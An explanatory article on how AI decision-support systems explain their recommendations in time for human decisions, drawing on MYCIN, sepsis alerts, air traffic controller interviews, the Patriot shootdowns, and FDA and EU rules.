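# Real-time self-explanation by AI decision-support systems and the human-machine dialogue it requires

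## What real-time self-explanation is and where the idea came from

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. This decision-maker may be a doctor, a pilot, an air traffic controller or a military commander. In real-time self-explanation, the system explains its own recommendation while the decision-maker can still use the explanation to decide whether to accept, change or reject the advice. The idea goes back to medical programs of the 1970s. It fell out of favor along with those programs and returned in the 2010s, when software that learns from data had become very capable but very hard to understand.

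Decision support differs from automation in who acts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into levels on this basis in a March 2024 concept paper. At Level 1, which is decision support, the system assists, and the human user makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself while the user oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act.

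### One recommendation, from data to action

In an invented example, a hospital runs a system that watches ward patients for sepsis, the life-threatening organ damage that can follow when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. The system reads a patient's record, including vital signs and laboratory results. One of these results, the level of lactate in the blood, tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, and the patient's latest reading is nine hours old. A model, in effect a large formula fitted to the records of past patients, combines these data into a single figure, a 40% risk of sepsis, compared with a ward average of 10%. The hospital's alert threshold is 20%, so a warning appears on the doctor's screen. The doctor has ten minutes to decide whether to start treatment, order a fresh lactate test, examine the patient again or dismiss the alert.

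The 40% is a prediction. The 20% threshold is a policy, because somebody at the hospital had to judge how many false alarms to accept for each early catch. The doctor makes the treatment decision, and might accept the 40% but think the threshold too low for this ward, or accept the threshold but doubt the 40%. Without further explanation, the doctor also cannot tell whether the prediction used a lactate result from this morning or last night.

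### What counts as an explanation, and who gives it

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things that the hospital might produce. Developers write documentation before the system goes into use. It describes the model in general, including the patients whose data it learned from, the tests it passed and the wards it suits, but contains nothing about this patient's lactate. A justification comes after the decision and is for someone the decision affected, such as a family asking why treatment started late. The Alan Turing Institute addresses this audience in its guidance on explaining AI decisions, where it asks how to turn a system's logic into easily understandable reasons for "decision recipients". A real-time explanation concerns this patient and reaches the doctor within the ten minutes available for the decision.

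Designers can easily find evidence that people want one kind of explanation and then build another. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers about an imagined AI system that detects a conflict between aircraft at peak traffic and proposes a solution. They asked about eleven goals for which a controller might want an explanation. All eight controllers wanted one for writing a report, and seven wanted one for communicating the decision to a supervisor. They were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own assessment. The study cannot settle what controllers need on a busy shift, because it had only eight participants, who imagined the scenario on a video call. But the strongest demand was for help accounting for a decision afterwards, and a designer who heard only that controllers want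 explanations could easily put that material on the radar screen.

Some definitions leave open who does the explaining. One by Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, which the software-quality reference arc42 reproduces, requires only that some "entity" give the addressee information that makes the system understandable. That entity could be the system, a colleague or a second piece of software. Self-explanation is narrower because the system that made the recommendation must also explain it.

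The narrower sense matters because a common technique trains a second, simpler model to imitate the first, using the original's inputs and outputs. Developers choose a form for the second model that people can read, often a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Chaput, Cordier and Mille (2021) point out in *Explanation for Humans, for Machines, for Human-Machine Interactions?* that such an explanation may not match the original model's reasoning. On the ward, the second model might reach 40% using temperature and blood pressure when the original had relied on lactate. The doctor would then read a sensible explanation, see no reason to repeat the lactate test, and be worse off than with no explanation.

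Faithfulness, which is missing there, is the degree to which an explanation names what produced the output. Self-explanation does not guarantee it, because a language model can write fluent reasons for its own answer that leave out whatever drove the answer. The original system has access to its own computation, but its designers may or may not make use of that access.

EASA's definition of explainability adds the element of time. It covers the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with an appropriate level of detail and appropriate timing. EASA then divides explainability by audience:

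- Operational explainability is for end users, such as flight crew and air traffic controllers, who need explanations that fit the operation in progress.
- Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators, who want to trace how inputs lead to outputs, find bias in the data and locate the conditions in which the model performs poorly.

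EASA's concept paper describes these kinds of explanation separately and mentions timing only in the operational description. An investigator can wait a week for an answer. The detail needed also depends on the reader. On a hospital ward, the engineer who maintains the sepsis model might want the weight of every input, while the doctor can use perhaps two lines, which should mention the lactate. The concept paper is meant to prepare for future rules and is not yet binding. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue for comment, which would extend the guidance to Level 3 and to further AI techniques.

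### MYCIN, which could read back its rules

The best-known early attempt at self-explanation is MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from experts. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. Each conclusion had a number, here 0.8, for how strongly the experts would believe it if the conditions definitely held.

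MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as determining the identity of an organism. It looked for rules that could achieve the goal and turned the conditions of those rules into new goals. When it needed a fact that only the physician could supply, it prompted the physician, who could type WHY in response. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces an exchange in which a physician does this.

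The program has just asked its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the user responds with WHY, the program first prints how it has interpreted the word, which could mean several things. It then states that it is trying to determine the category of the organism and lists the facts it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). Finally, it gives the rule that makes the question worth asking. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes many from the gut.

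The physician types WHY again, and the program goes one step up the chain. It replies that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity, and displays the rule that connects them. Next the physician asks HOW the program established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN cites another rule, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). Finally, the physician asks HOW about the staining result, and MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question in which the physician had entered it.

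That last reply is more useful than it looks because it traces the conclusion back to a fact that a person typed in, perhaps wrongly. On the sepsis ward, the equivalent would be an explanation that traces the 40% back to a blood sample and the time a nurse drew it.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of every goal it pursued, every rule it tried, and why any rule failed. WHY moved up that record and HOW moved down it. Because the explanations came directly from the computation, they were faithful in a way that later systems have struggled to match. They also depended on the program stopping to ask questions. Scott and colleagues note that if a system reaches its conclusion without asking any, the user has no chance to query it along the way. The sepsis system works like this, taking its data from the patient's record, and the doctor first learns of its assessment when the alert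 appears.

### What the rules left out

The facility had begun as a tool for programmers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's original developer, added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp, to help find faults. The team then realised that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question.

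William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, tried to use the system's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON, but the explanations helped them surprisingly little. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) traced the problem to knowledge missing from the rules. For example, one rule was, in effect, not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. When asked to explain the rule, MYCIN could only display it. The program did not contain the medical reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth.

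Another of Clancey's examples is a rule that links steroid treatment to certain unusual causes of meningitis. The rule names the bacteria and attaches numbers to them, but it omits the reason for the link, which is that steroids weaken the immune response and so let bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection. The order of MYCIN's questions could also mislead students, who might suppose that the program tested one possibility before another for a clinical reason, when often it was only trying its rules in numerical order.

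Clancey argues that the missing reasons matter to busy physicians, not just students, because experts can break a rule in an unusual case by reasoning about what justifies it. A physician who knows that tetracycline discolours teeth can weigh that harm against a dangerous infection when no other drug is available, whereas one who knows only the rule can just obey or ignore it.

Clancey noted, however, that when the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they themselves followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. So most of the missing reasons were not steps that the experts had consciously taken and then failed to write down. There is also no natural place to stop supplying reasons, since the tetracycline explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, went further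 and described such justifications as "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule without proving it correct.

Explaining how the program reached its output is therefore different from explaining why anyone should believe that output, and MYCIN could do only the first. A sepsis system that faithfully reports "lactate raised the risk" has the same limitation, and the doctor has to supply the physiology.

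Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, listed complaints about MYCIN-style explanations that were familiar by the end of the 1980s. The explanations followed the structure of the program's knowledge whether or not that suited the reader, were long and repetitive, gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview, and ignored what the user already knew. Gilbert thought they helped people debugging a system but had limited value for most others, as their origin would suggest. Gilbert's remedy was for the user and system to work out the explanation together through dialogue.

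### Learned models and the DARPA programme

Chaput and colleagues, drawing on a 1985 analysis by Swartout and Moore, cite weak explanations as a significant reason that rule-based expert systems fell out of favour, along with physicians' inability to bring their own knowledge of the case into the program. The machine-learned models that replaced them are even harder to explain, because nobody writes their steps. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often millions of them or more, until its outputs fit past examples, so the finished model contains no sentence for a WHY command to print. Chaput and colleagues write that even the designers lack access to the meaning of the decisions that such a model supports.

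In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a programme on "explainable artificial intelligence", a term that has remained in use. DARPA imagined a user who could not get answers to basic questions about a machine-learning system: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds and when it fails, when the user can trust it, and how the user can correct an error.

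MYCIN could have partly answered the first two questions, since it logged the rules that failed as well as those that succeeded. The questions about success, failure and trust concern how the system performs over many cases, so even a faithful trace of a single case cannot answer them. A doctor could have a perfect list of the inputs behind the 40% and still not know how often patients with that score turn out to have sepsis, or whether the model does worse when a laboratory result is old. Researchers have since produced many methods for explaining individual outputs of learned models, but these mostly address "why did you do this?".

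### Following advice too much and too little

EASA's concept paper lists helping to build trust among the purposes of explanation for end users. That is an odd aim on its own, because a successful explanation may also lower trust. A doctor who learns that the lactate result is nine hours old should perhaps trust the 40% less. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged the danger that people may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs.

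Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. Suppose another patient on the same ward scores 15%, under the threshold for an alert. A nurse mentions that this patient seems confused, which can be a sign of sepsis, but the doctor does not go and look because there was no warning.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. These terms need care when the advice is a probability, because a 40% risk estimate is not wrong just because the patient turns out to be well; six in ten such patients should be. If the lactate has fallen since the last test, and an up-to-date result would have brought the estimate below 20%, a doctor who starts treatment based on the alert alone has over-relied on it. If the lactate has kept rising and the patient does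 have sepsis, a doctor who notices the old result, decides the whole estimate is worthless and dismisses the alert has under-relied on it. The on-screen note "lactate nine hours old" could prevent the first mistake but help cause the second.

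## When a system needs to explain itself before the person acts

An explanation has to arrive before the decision if it could change what the person does and the person has time to check it. When either condition fails, an explanation the next day is usually just as useful, and designers would do better to spend the effort proving that the system is accurate. People disagree about how often both conditions hold, especially in medicine, and American and European regulators have answered the question differently.

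### What the doctor can still change

The most obvious reason to explain in time is to catch errors. A doctor who learns within the ten minutes that the sepsis system used a nine-hour-old lactate result can order another test, and a bedside analyser returns the result in a few minutes. If the doctor learns this the next day, the hospital can fix whatever delayed the laboratory data, which will help later patients, but this patient will already have had the treatment or gone without it.

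Other errors lie in the model itself. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of the project's models learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra attention saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would have sent home some of its highest-risk patients. The researchers noticed the problem because this model consisted of rules they could read. They decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same pattern and they couldn't inspect it to check. They did this before any patient depended on the software, which is the right time to find a flaw that affects everyone with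 asthma. Explanation at the bedside is for errors that arise in a single case, such as an old result or a mislabelled blood sample.

A system may also meet conditions outside its operating domain, the range for which its developers built and tested it. Suppose the patient had a seizure shortly before last night's blood sample. A seizure can raise lactate for an hour or two without any infection, and if nobody has recorded it, no automatic check can detect it. A doctor who knows about the seizure and reads that lactate raised the risk can see that the seizure may explain the result. If the software can recognise the problem, as when the patient is twelve and the model was trained only on adults, the system should withhold the score rather than explain it. Reviewing hundreds of cases afterwards can also reveal a group of patients for whom the model fails, which no doctor could see from a single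 case.

The hospital will also hold the doctor responsible for the treatment, which is fair only if the doctor had some basis for deciding otherwise. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the blame fell on a human operator who had little control over an automated system, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A later explanation can help an investigator assign blame, but it comes too late to inform the doctor's decision. People may also shape a later explanation to suit themselves. Two of the eight air traffic controllers whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed liked the idea that AI could write an incident report in a way that protected them.

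The last reason is that the person may disagree with the system. Suppose a doctor looks at a patient and thinks "this isn't sepsis", but the screen shows a 40% chance. Whether the doctor should move towards the system's figure depends on where the doubt comes from. If it comes from having just watched the patient eat breakfast and chat, which the model has no data on, the doctor should lower the estimate. If it comes from the normal temperature on the chart, the score already accounts for that, and lowering the estimate would count the same fact twice. To tell these cases apart, the doctor needs a list of the model's inputs as well as the number. Waiting to see what happens is a poor substitute, even for learning who was right, because six in ten patients with this score turn out not to have sepsis.

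### The case for proving accuracy instead

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that doctors have never held themselves to the standard of explanation that people now want to impose on AI. They rely on evidence that a treatment works, even when they don't know how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of how it works.

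Doctors have harmed patients by acting on confident explanations. Cardiologists once gave certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, reasoning that such beats often precede sudden death. A trial in the late 1980s found that more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is patchy, verifying results matters more than being able to explain them. A rule that forces hospitals to use a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would lead to more deaths. London recommends that developers validate a system for a specific task and that users keep to that task.

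Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, object on more technical grounds that current methods don't provide the explanations people hope for at the bedside. They discuss heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model but don't show what it responded to there. When part of the lung lights up on a chest X-ray, the model may have responded to the cloudy shadow of pneumonia or to something in the same area with no medical meaning, and the radiologist assumes it was the pneumonia. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing on patients from several places, and would keep explanation methods mainly for developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour as a whole.

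Sepsis prediction offers good evidence for their side. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a version of a commercial model from the records company Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A doctor could have read a perfect explanation of every alert without suspecting that the model missed so many patients, because those patients triggered no alerts to explain.

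The remaining objection is that a person with seconds to act can't read an explanation, and that reading a long one takes attention away from the patient.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

London's comparison with aspirin also supports requiring some kinds of explanation. A doctor can prescribe aspirin without knowing how it works, but needs to know the dose, whether the patient is allergic and whether they have already taken some. The age of the lactate result is information of this sort. It concerns what went into this particular recommendation, so London's argument against demanding mechanisms doesn't apply to it. Much of the dispute comes from using the word "explanation" for both mechanisms and this kind of information.

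But if the hospital validated its model on ordinary ward records, in which lactate results are often hours old, the 40% already reflects the usual mixture of fresh and old results. A doctor who lowers it to 25% because the lactate looks stale may well make it less accurate. The note about the lactate is still useful, but only because a new blood test would give a better estimate. Designers who display such a fact should probably also display the action that goes with it, in this case repeating the test.

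Cynthia Rudin (2019) answered doubts like those of Ghassemi and colleagues by arguing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can read in the first place. Rudin holds that for structured data with meaningful variables, such as laboratory results and vital signs, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. This is a fair answer for the sepsis ward, but it helps less with X-rays, where nobody can write down the variables in advance.

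Emergencies said to leave "no time" for explanation differ in how much time they actually allow. Ten minutes is enough for two lines of text and a blood test. People can also learn in training how a system tends to behave, and then need only a brief cue. These approaches help less as the time shrinks. Even when there is time, an explanation may do harm, since some experiments have found that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

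### When air traffic controllers want explanations

The interviews by Fennedy and colleagues give some idea of what people working under time pressure would ask for. The researchers kept the imagined traffic conflict the same and varied why the controller might want to know more about the AI's advice.

When the advice matched their own plan, seven of the eight controllers wanted no explanation. When they disagreed with the advice, wanted to adjust it or had to balance several objectives, half wanted one, and the rest declined or were undecided. One controller saw no need to hear the reasons for advice they would already have rejected. Another thought an explanation could completely change the decision, particularly if the AI had detected something the controller had missed.

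Less expectedly, five controllers thought an explanation unnecessary when they didn't know whether to trust the advice, and one said they would doubt any explanation from a system they distrusted. Two wanted explanations on demand, and one of them wanted these at least two or three minutes before a conflict alert. Six wanted explanations to learn from the AI or to understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently, but two controllers considered such explanations more important after live operations than during them.

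The controllers also ranked the goals by importance. Ensuring safety ranked highest, with a median rank of 1.5 out of 11. Writing reports and communicating with supervisors ranked lowest, with medians of 9.25 and 9.5, even though almost all the controllers had wanted explanations for them. With eight people, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant, but the contrast suggests that the number of requests for an explanation is not a reliable measure of its importance, since people may ask most readily for explanations that save them paperwork.

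The explanations controllers want may also differ from the ones that would protect them. If a controller and the system have both missed a third aircraft, the system's advice will match the controller's judgment, and the controller will see no reason to ask about it. A controller who wrongly rejects good advice may not feel the need for an explanation either. A "Why?" button, which one participant suggested, keeps the screen clear, but it helps only if the controller suspects there is something to find out. The system must therefore show the few facts that should raise that suspicion, such as the age of an old input, without being asked.

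### One minute to decide: the Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software sorted radar tracks by criteria that engineers had written, without machine learning, but the battery's operators were in much the same position as anyone who gets an urgent recommendation on a screen.

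According to the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, the software compared the Tornado's flight path with its stored criteria and classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria covered missiles from around the world and had not been narrowed to the ones Iraq might have. The battery sent a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's answering equipment had probably failed without the crew knowing, and the battery also lacked the codes for one of the two types of challenge. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about the wider airspace.

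The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. They fired at a Tornado jet, believing it was a missile coming at them. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

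On 2 April another Patriot engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would need changes to software, displays and training.

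An explanation in time might not have saved the Tornado. The display could have shown that the track matched a generic missile profile and that the battery was unable to send one of its two challenges. That might have raised a doubt, but the crew had few ways to resolve it except to wait, and waiting would have been fatal if the missile had been real. Most of the problems the British board found could have been corrected earlier: broad criteria, missing codes, missing communications and training that skipped false alarms. A crew that had learned before the war which aircraft the software tended to mistake for missiles might have used its minute differently. The case is therefore a stronger argument for explaining the system's weaknesses to its operators beforehand than for adding text to the screen.

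The same difficulty arises in the current debate about AI in fast military operations. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) argues that AI shortens decision times until commanders must act faster than experience or traditional procedures allow. Mackiewicz calls for human verification of lethal actions, especially where non-combatants are likely to die, along with after-action reports and independent review boards. But verification takes time, which the faster pace removes. A commander can slow down and accept the military risk, or decide in advance the conditions in which the software can be trusted enough to act on quickly.

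In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, argued that people are poor monitors of a system that rarely needs them, and that a crew without the expertise to judge a situation for itself does not really control the weapon. On that view, a rule that a human must approve each strike achieves little unless the crew also has the training and time that approval requires.

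### The FDA's urgency test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned the problem of time into a regulatory test. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads the exclusion. Software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
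2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or individual test results.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not direct their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the FDA's fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's document. The FDA also considers how automated the software is. It expects over-reliance to increase in urgent situations, when people can't adequately consider other information. The agency lists what developers should disclose for software that might qualify.

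The slides for the FDA's March public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), contain paired examples that isolate the effect of time. One program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Strictly, it fails the third criterion because it gives one specific output instead of a list of options, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A second program does the same for events in the next 24 hours. It fails the fourth criterion and stays under FDA oversight. The agency makes the same distinction between advice on chronic back pain and advice on acute back pain after an injury.

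The sepsis system counts as a regulated device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Even if the hospital's supplier added an excellent explanation, that classification would not change.

The FDA assumes that explanation is not an adequate safeguard in an emergency. For urgent decisions, it therefore regulates the software as a device and scrutinizes its safety and performance, rather than requiring better explanations. This approach is close to London's position. For slower decisions, the agency accepts that a professional who can check the advice is a safeguard.

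The test is rather blunt because the classification ignores how long an explanation takes to read. Anyone can read "lactate nine hours old" in two seconds, but nobody can review the development of a sepsis model in ten minutes. The boundary is also uncertain because, as the law firm Covington points out, the FDA has never defined "time critical". The 2022 guidance put urgency under the third criterion, and critics objected that Congress had written no such condition. Covington says the 2026 revision moved urgency to the fourth criterion and left the overall approach unchanged. The guidance is not binding, though the statute behind it is.

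### What European law requires, and for whom

The European Union has no equivalent urgency test. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed many of them. The table shows the position under the main European texts.

| Text | Who gets the information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisations that use a high-risk system, and the people who oversee it | Binding law, but the duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
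| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | Binding law, applicable since 2 August 2026, for Annex III systems only |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | People subject to automated decisions | Binding law, applicable |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Pilots, controllers, engineers, authorities and investigators | Published guidance, not binding |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Users, organisations and authorities in aviation | Draft of November 2025 |
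| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | The same groups, with advanced automation added | Draft of June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Neither article sets a time limit, but nobody can override a recommendation after acting on it, so Article 14 in effect requires that overseers have some of this information before they act.

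*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the paragraph of the EU AI Act that directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and data quality. Lawmakers therefore required both proven performance and a person able to question the system, and did not intend oversight to make up for inaccuracy.

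These duties begin in August 2028 for the sepsis system, which would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so these duties would not apply to the system a Patriot crew uses.

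Article 86 instead applies after a decision, allowing someone seriously affected by it to ask the organisation that made it for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), treats this right as a means of challenging decisions. The right already applies, but under the Omnibus the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027, so it has little practical effect until then. Annex III includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary ward monitoring, so the sepsis patient would probably have to seek an explanation by other means.

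In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be. If a company claims that the material contains trade secrets, it must show it to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

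That right mainly concerns decisions made without a person. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies heavily on it. A hospital whose doctors always follow the alert might therefore find it harder to argue that a human made the decision.

The AI Act's technical requirements do not apply directly to aircraft systems, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, to turn those requirements into detailed specifications, and still described it as a proposal in September 2026. Until new rules arrive, developers of tools for controllers have mostly guidance to work from, including EASA's objectives for the timing of explanations and for dialogue.

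EASA's automation levels indicate where real-time explanation matters. At Level 0, below decision support, AI processes information without direct contact with the user or any link to a decision, so nobody needs a live explanation. At Level 1, a person needs an explanation to decide, and at Level 2, to judge whether to override the system. At Level 3, there may be nobody available to intervene, and explanations are mainly for engineers and investigators. EASA also suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should have it if people rely on the tool without that check. The FDA's fourth criterion follows much the same logic.

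### Deciding whether to explain in time

A designer can work through four questions for each kind of recommendation.

1. How much time is left after subtracting the time that the action itself takes? If the remainder is too short for reading and checking, move the explanation into training and later review, and go to the fourth question. The sepsis doctor has time for two lines and a bedside lactate test. The Patriot crew had hardly any.

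2. What does each kind of error cost? If the hospital's 20% threshold marks the point at which treating and not treating are equally good, it implies that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless treatment, since the odds at 20% are one to four. Suppose that over 100 alerts an explanation spares ten healthy patients treatment but leads doctors to dismiss two with sepsis. The gain is ten and the loss is eight, before counting any delay. With three dismissed, the loss is twelve and the explanation has done more harm than good.

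3. Can the person check the advice against something the system lacks? A doctor can examine the patient, and a controller can ask a pilot. A person with no independent source of information can only find the explanation convincing or unconvincing, and the designer should put the effort into validation.

4. Is there a safe default, an action that costs little whether the advice is right or wrong? On the ward, the doctor can take blood for tests at once and start treatment if the answer will be slow. Where a default exists and time is short, the system should recommend it and leave the reasons for later. Where there is neither time nor a safe default, someone has to settle beforehand the conditions in which people may act on the system's advice, using evidence of how it performs in them, and keep it out of use elsewhere.

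## What to disclose about the recommendation, its data and its limits

A hospital system could report hundreds of facts about a single sepsis score, but a doctor with ten minutes has time for only a handful. The designer can choose among them by asking whether each fact could change what the doctor does next. For example, learning that a lactate result is old could lead the doctor to order another test. The model's mathematical type may matter to an engineer, but it wouldn't change what the doctor does at the bedside. Besides the system's confidence, seven kinds of information could change the doctor's next step for at least some patients.

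| What to disclose | On the sepsis ward | What the doctor can decide with it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and its alternatives | Repeat the lactate test, or treat first if the result will be slow | Which actions to weigh against each other |
| The main reasons | Lactate, breathing rate, blood pressure | Whether something else, such as a seizure, accounts for them |
| The inputs used | Vital signs and laboratory results, but no nurses' notes | Whether a bedside observation is new evidence or already in the score |
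| Inputs missing or out of date | Lactate nine hours old | Whether to get better data before acting |
| Fit with the operating domain | Adults on general wards | Whether to use the score at all |
| Groups or conditions where the system does worse | Chronic liver disease, which slows the removal of lactate from the blood | How far to rely on the score over an examination |
| What the system cannot judge | Whether the patient would want intensive care | What to settle by other means |

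A tool's operating domain includes the question it answers as well as the patients it suits. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cites a case involving INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. Its users applied it at an earlier stage of care, to choose a first treatment for the disease, and it gave them poor recommendations.

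### Where the list comes from

Four official documents and research models cover most of these items, each with a different gap.

The FDA recommends four disclosures for software that seeks exemption from device regulation. The first three are the product's purpose, users and patients; the inputs it needs and how good they must be; and how its developers built and tested it, including any groups for which its performance is untested or varies widely. The fourth is information about the individual patient, with "other knowns/unknowns" such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. Developers may put the first three in the software or its labelling, but the FDA recommends showing the patient's unknowns in the output itself. A sepsis alert cannot qualify for the exemption, but the list is a good starting point for deciding what the alert should disclose, and following it would put the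 old lactate result on the screen.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes that a system should give reasons for its outputs. Its audience should be able to understand these reasons, which should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, a property also called faithfulness. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended and only when it has enough confidence in its answer. In the paper's example, software that identifies birds should report that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple, and that the image is too poor to name the species when given a blurred picture of a bird.

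If a system applied that principle strictly and withheld its score whenever an input was old, it would show no score for patients who might have sepsis, and their doctors would take this as reassurance. It makes more sense to withhold the score only for untested groups, such as children, and to show it with a warning when the data are merely worse than usual. A withheld score also needs a visible notice, so that nobody mistakes it for a low one.

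Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), working for the US Army Research Laboratory, developed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model for people who supervise robots. It draws on an older theory in which a person perceives a situation, understands it, and then predicts what will happen. Level 1 covers the software's current actions and goals, Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and Level 3 adds the outcomes it expects, including the chance of failure. Neither the FDA's list nor NIST's principles include expected outcomes, which matter a great deal when someone must choose between two courses of action. The sepsis model can provide little at Level 3 because it predicts who has sepsis, not how this patient would do with or without antibiotics. A doctor could easily read a high score as a prediction that treatment will help.

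The longest list came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the US certification programme for electronic health records. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to offer users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, test results and maintenance plans.

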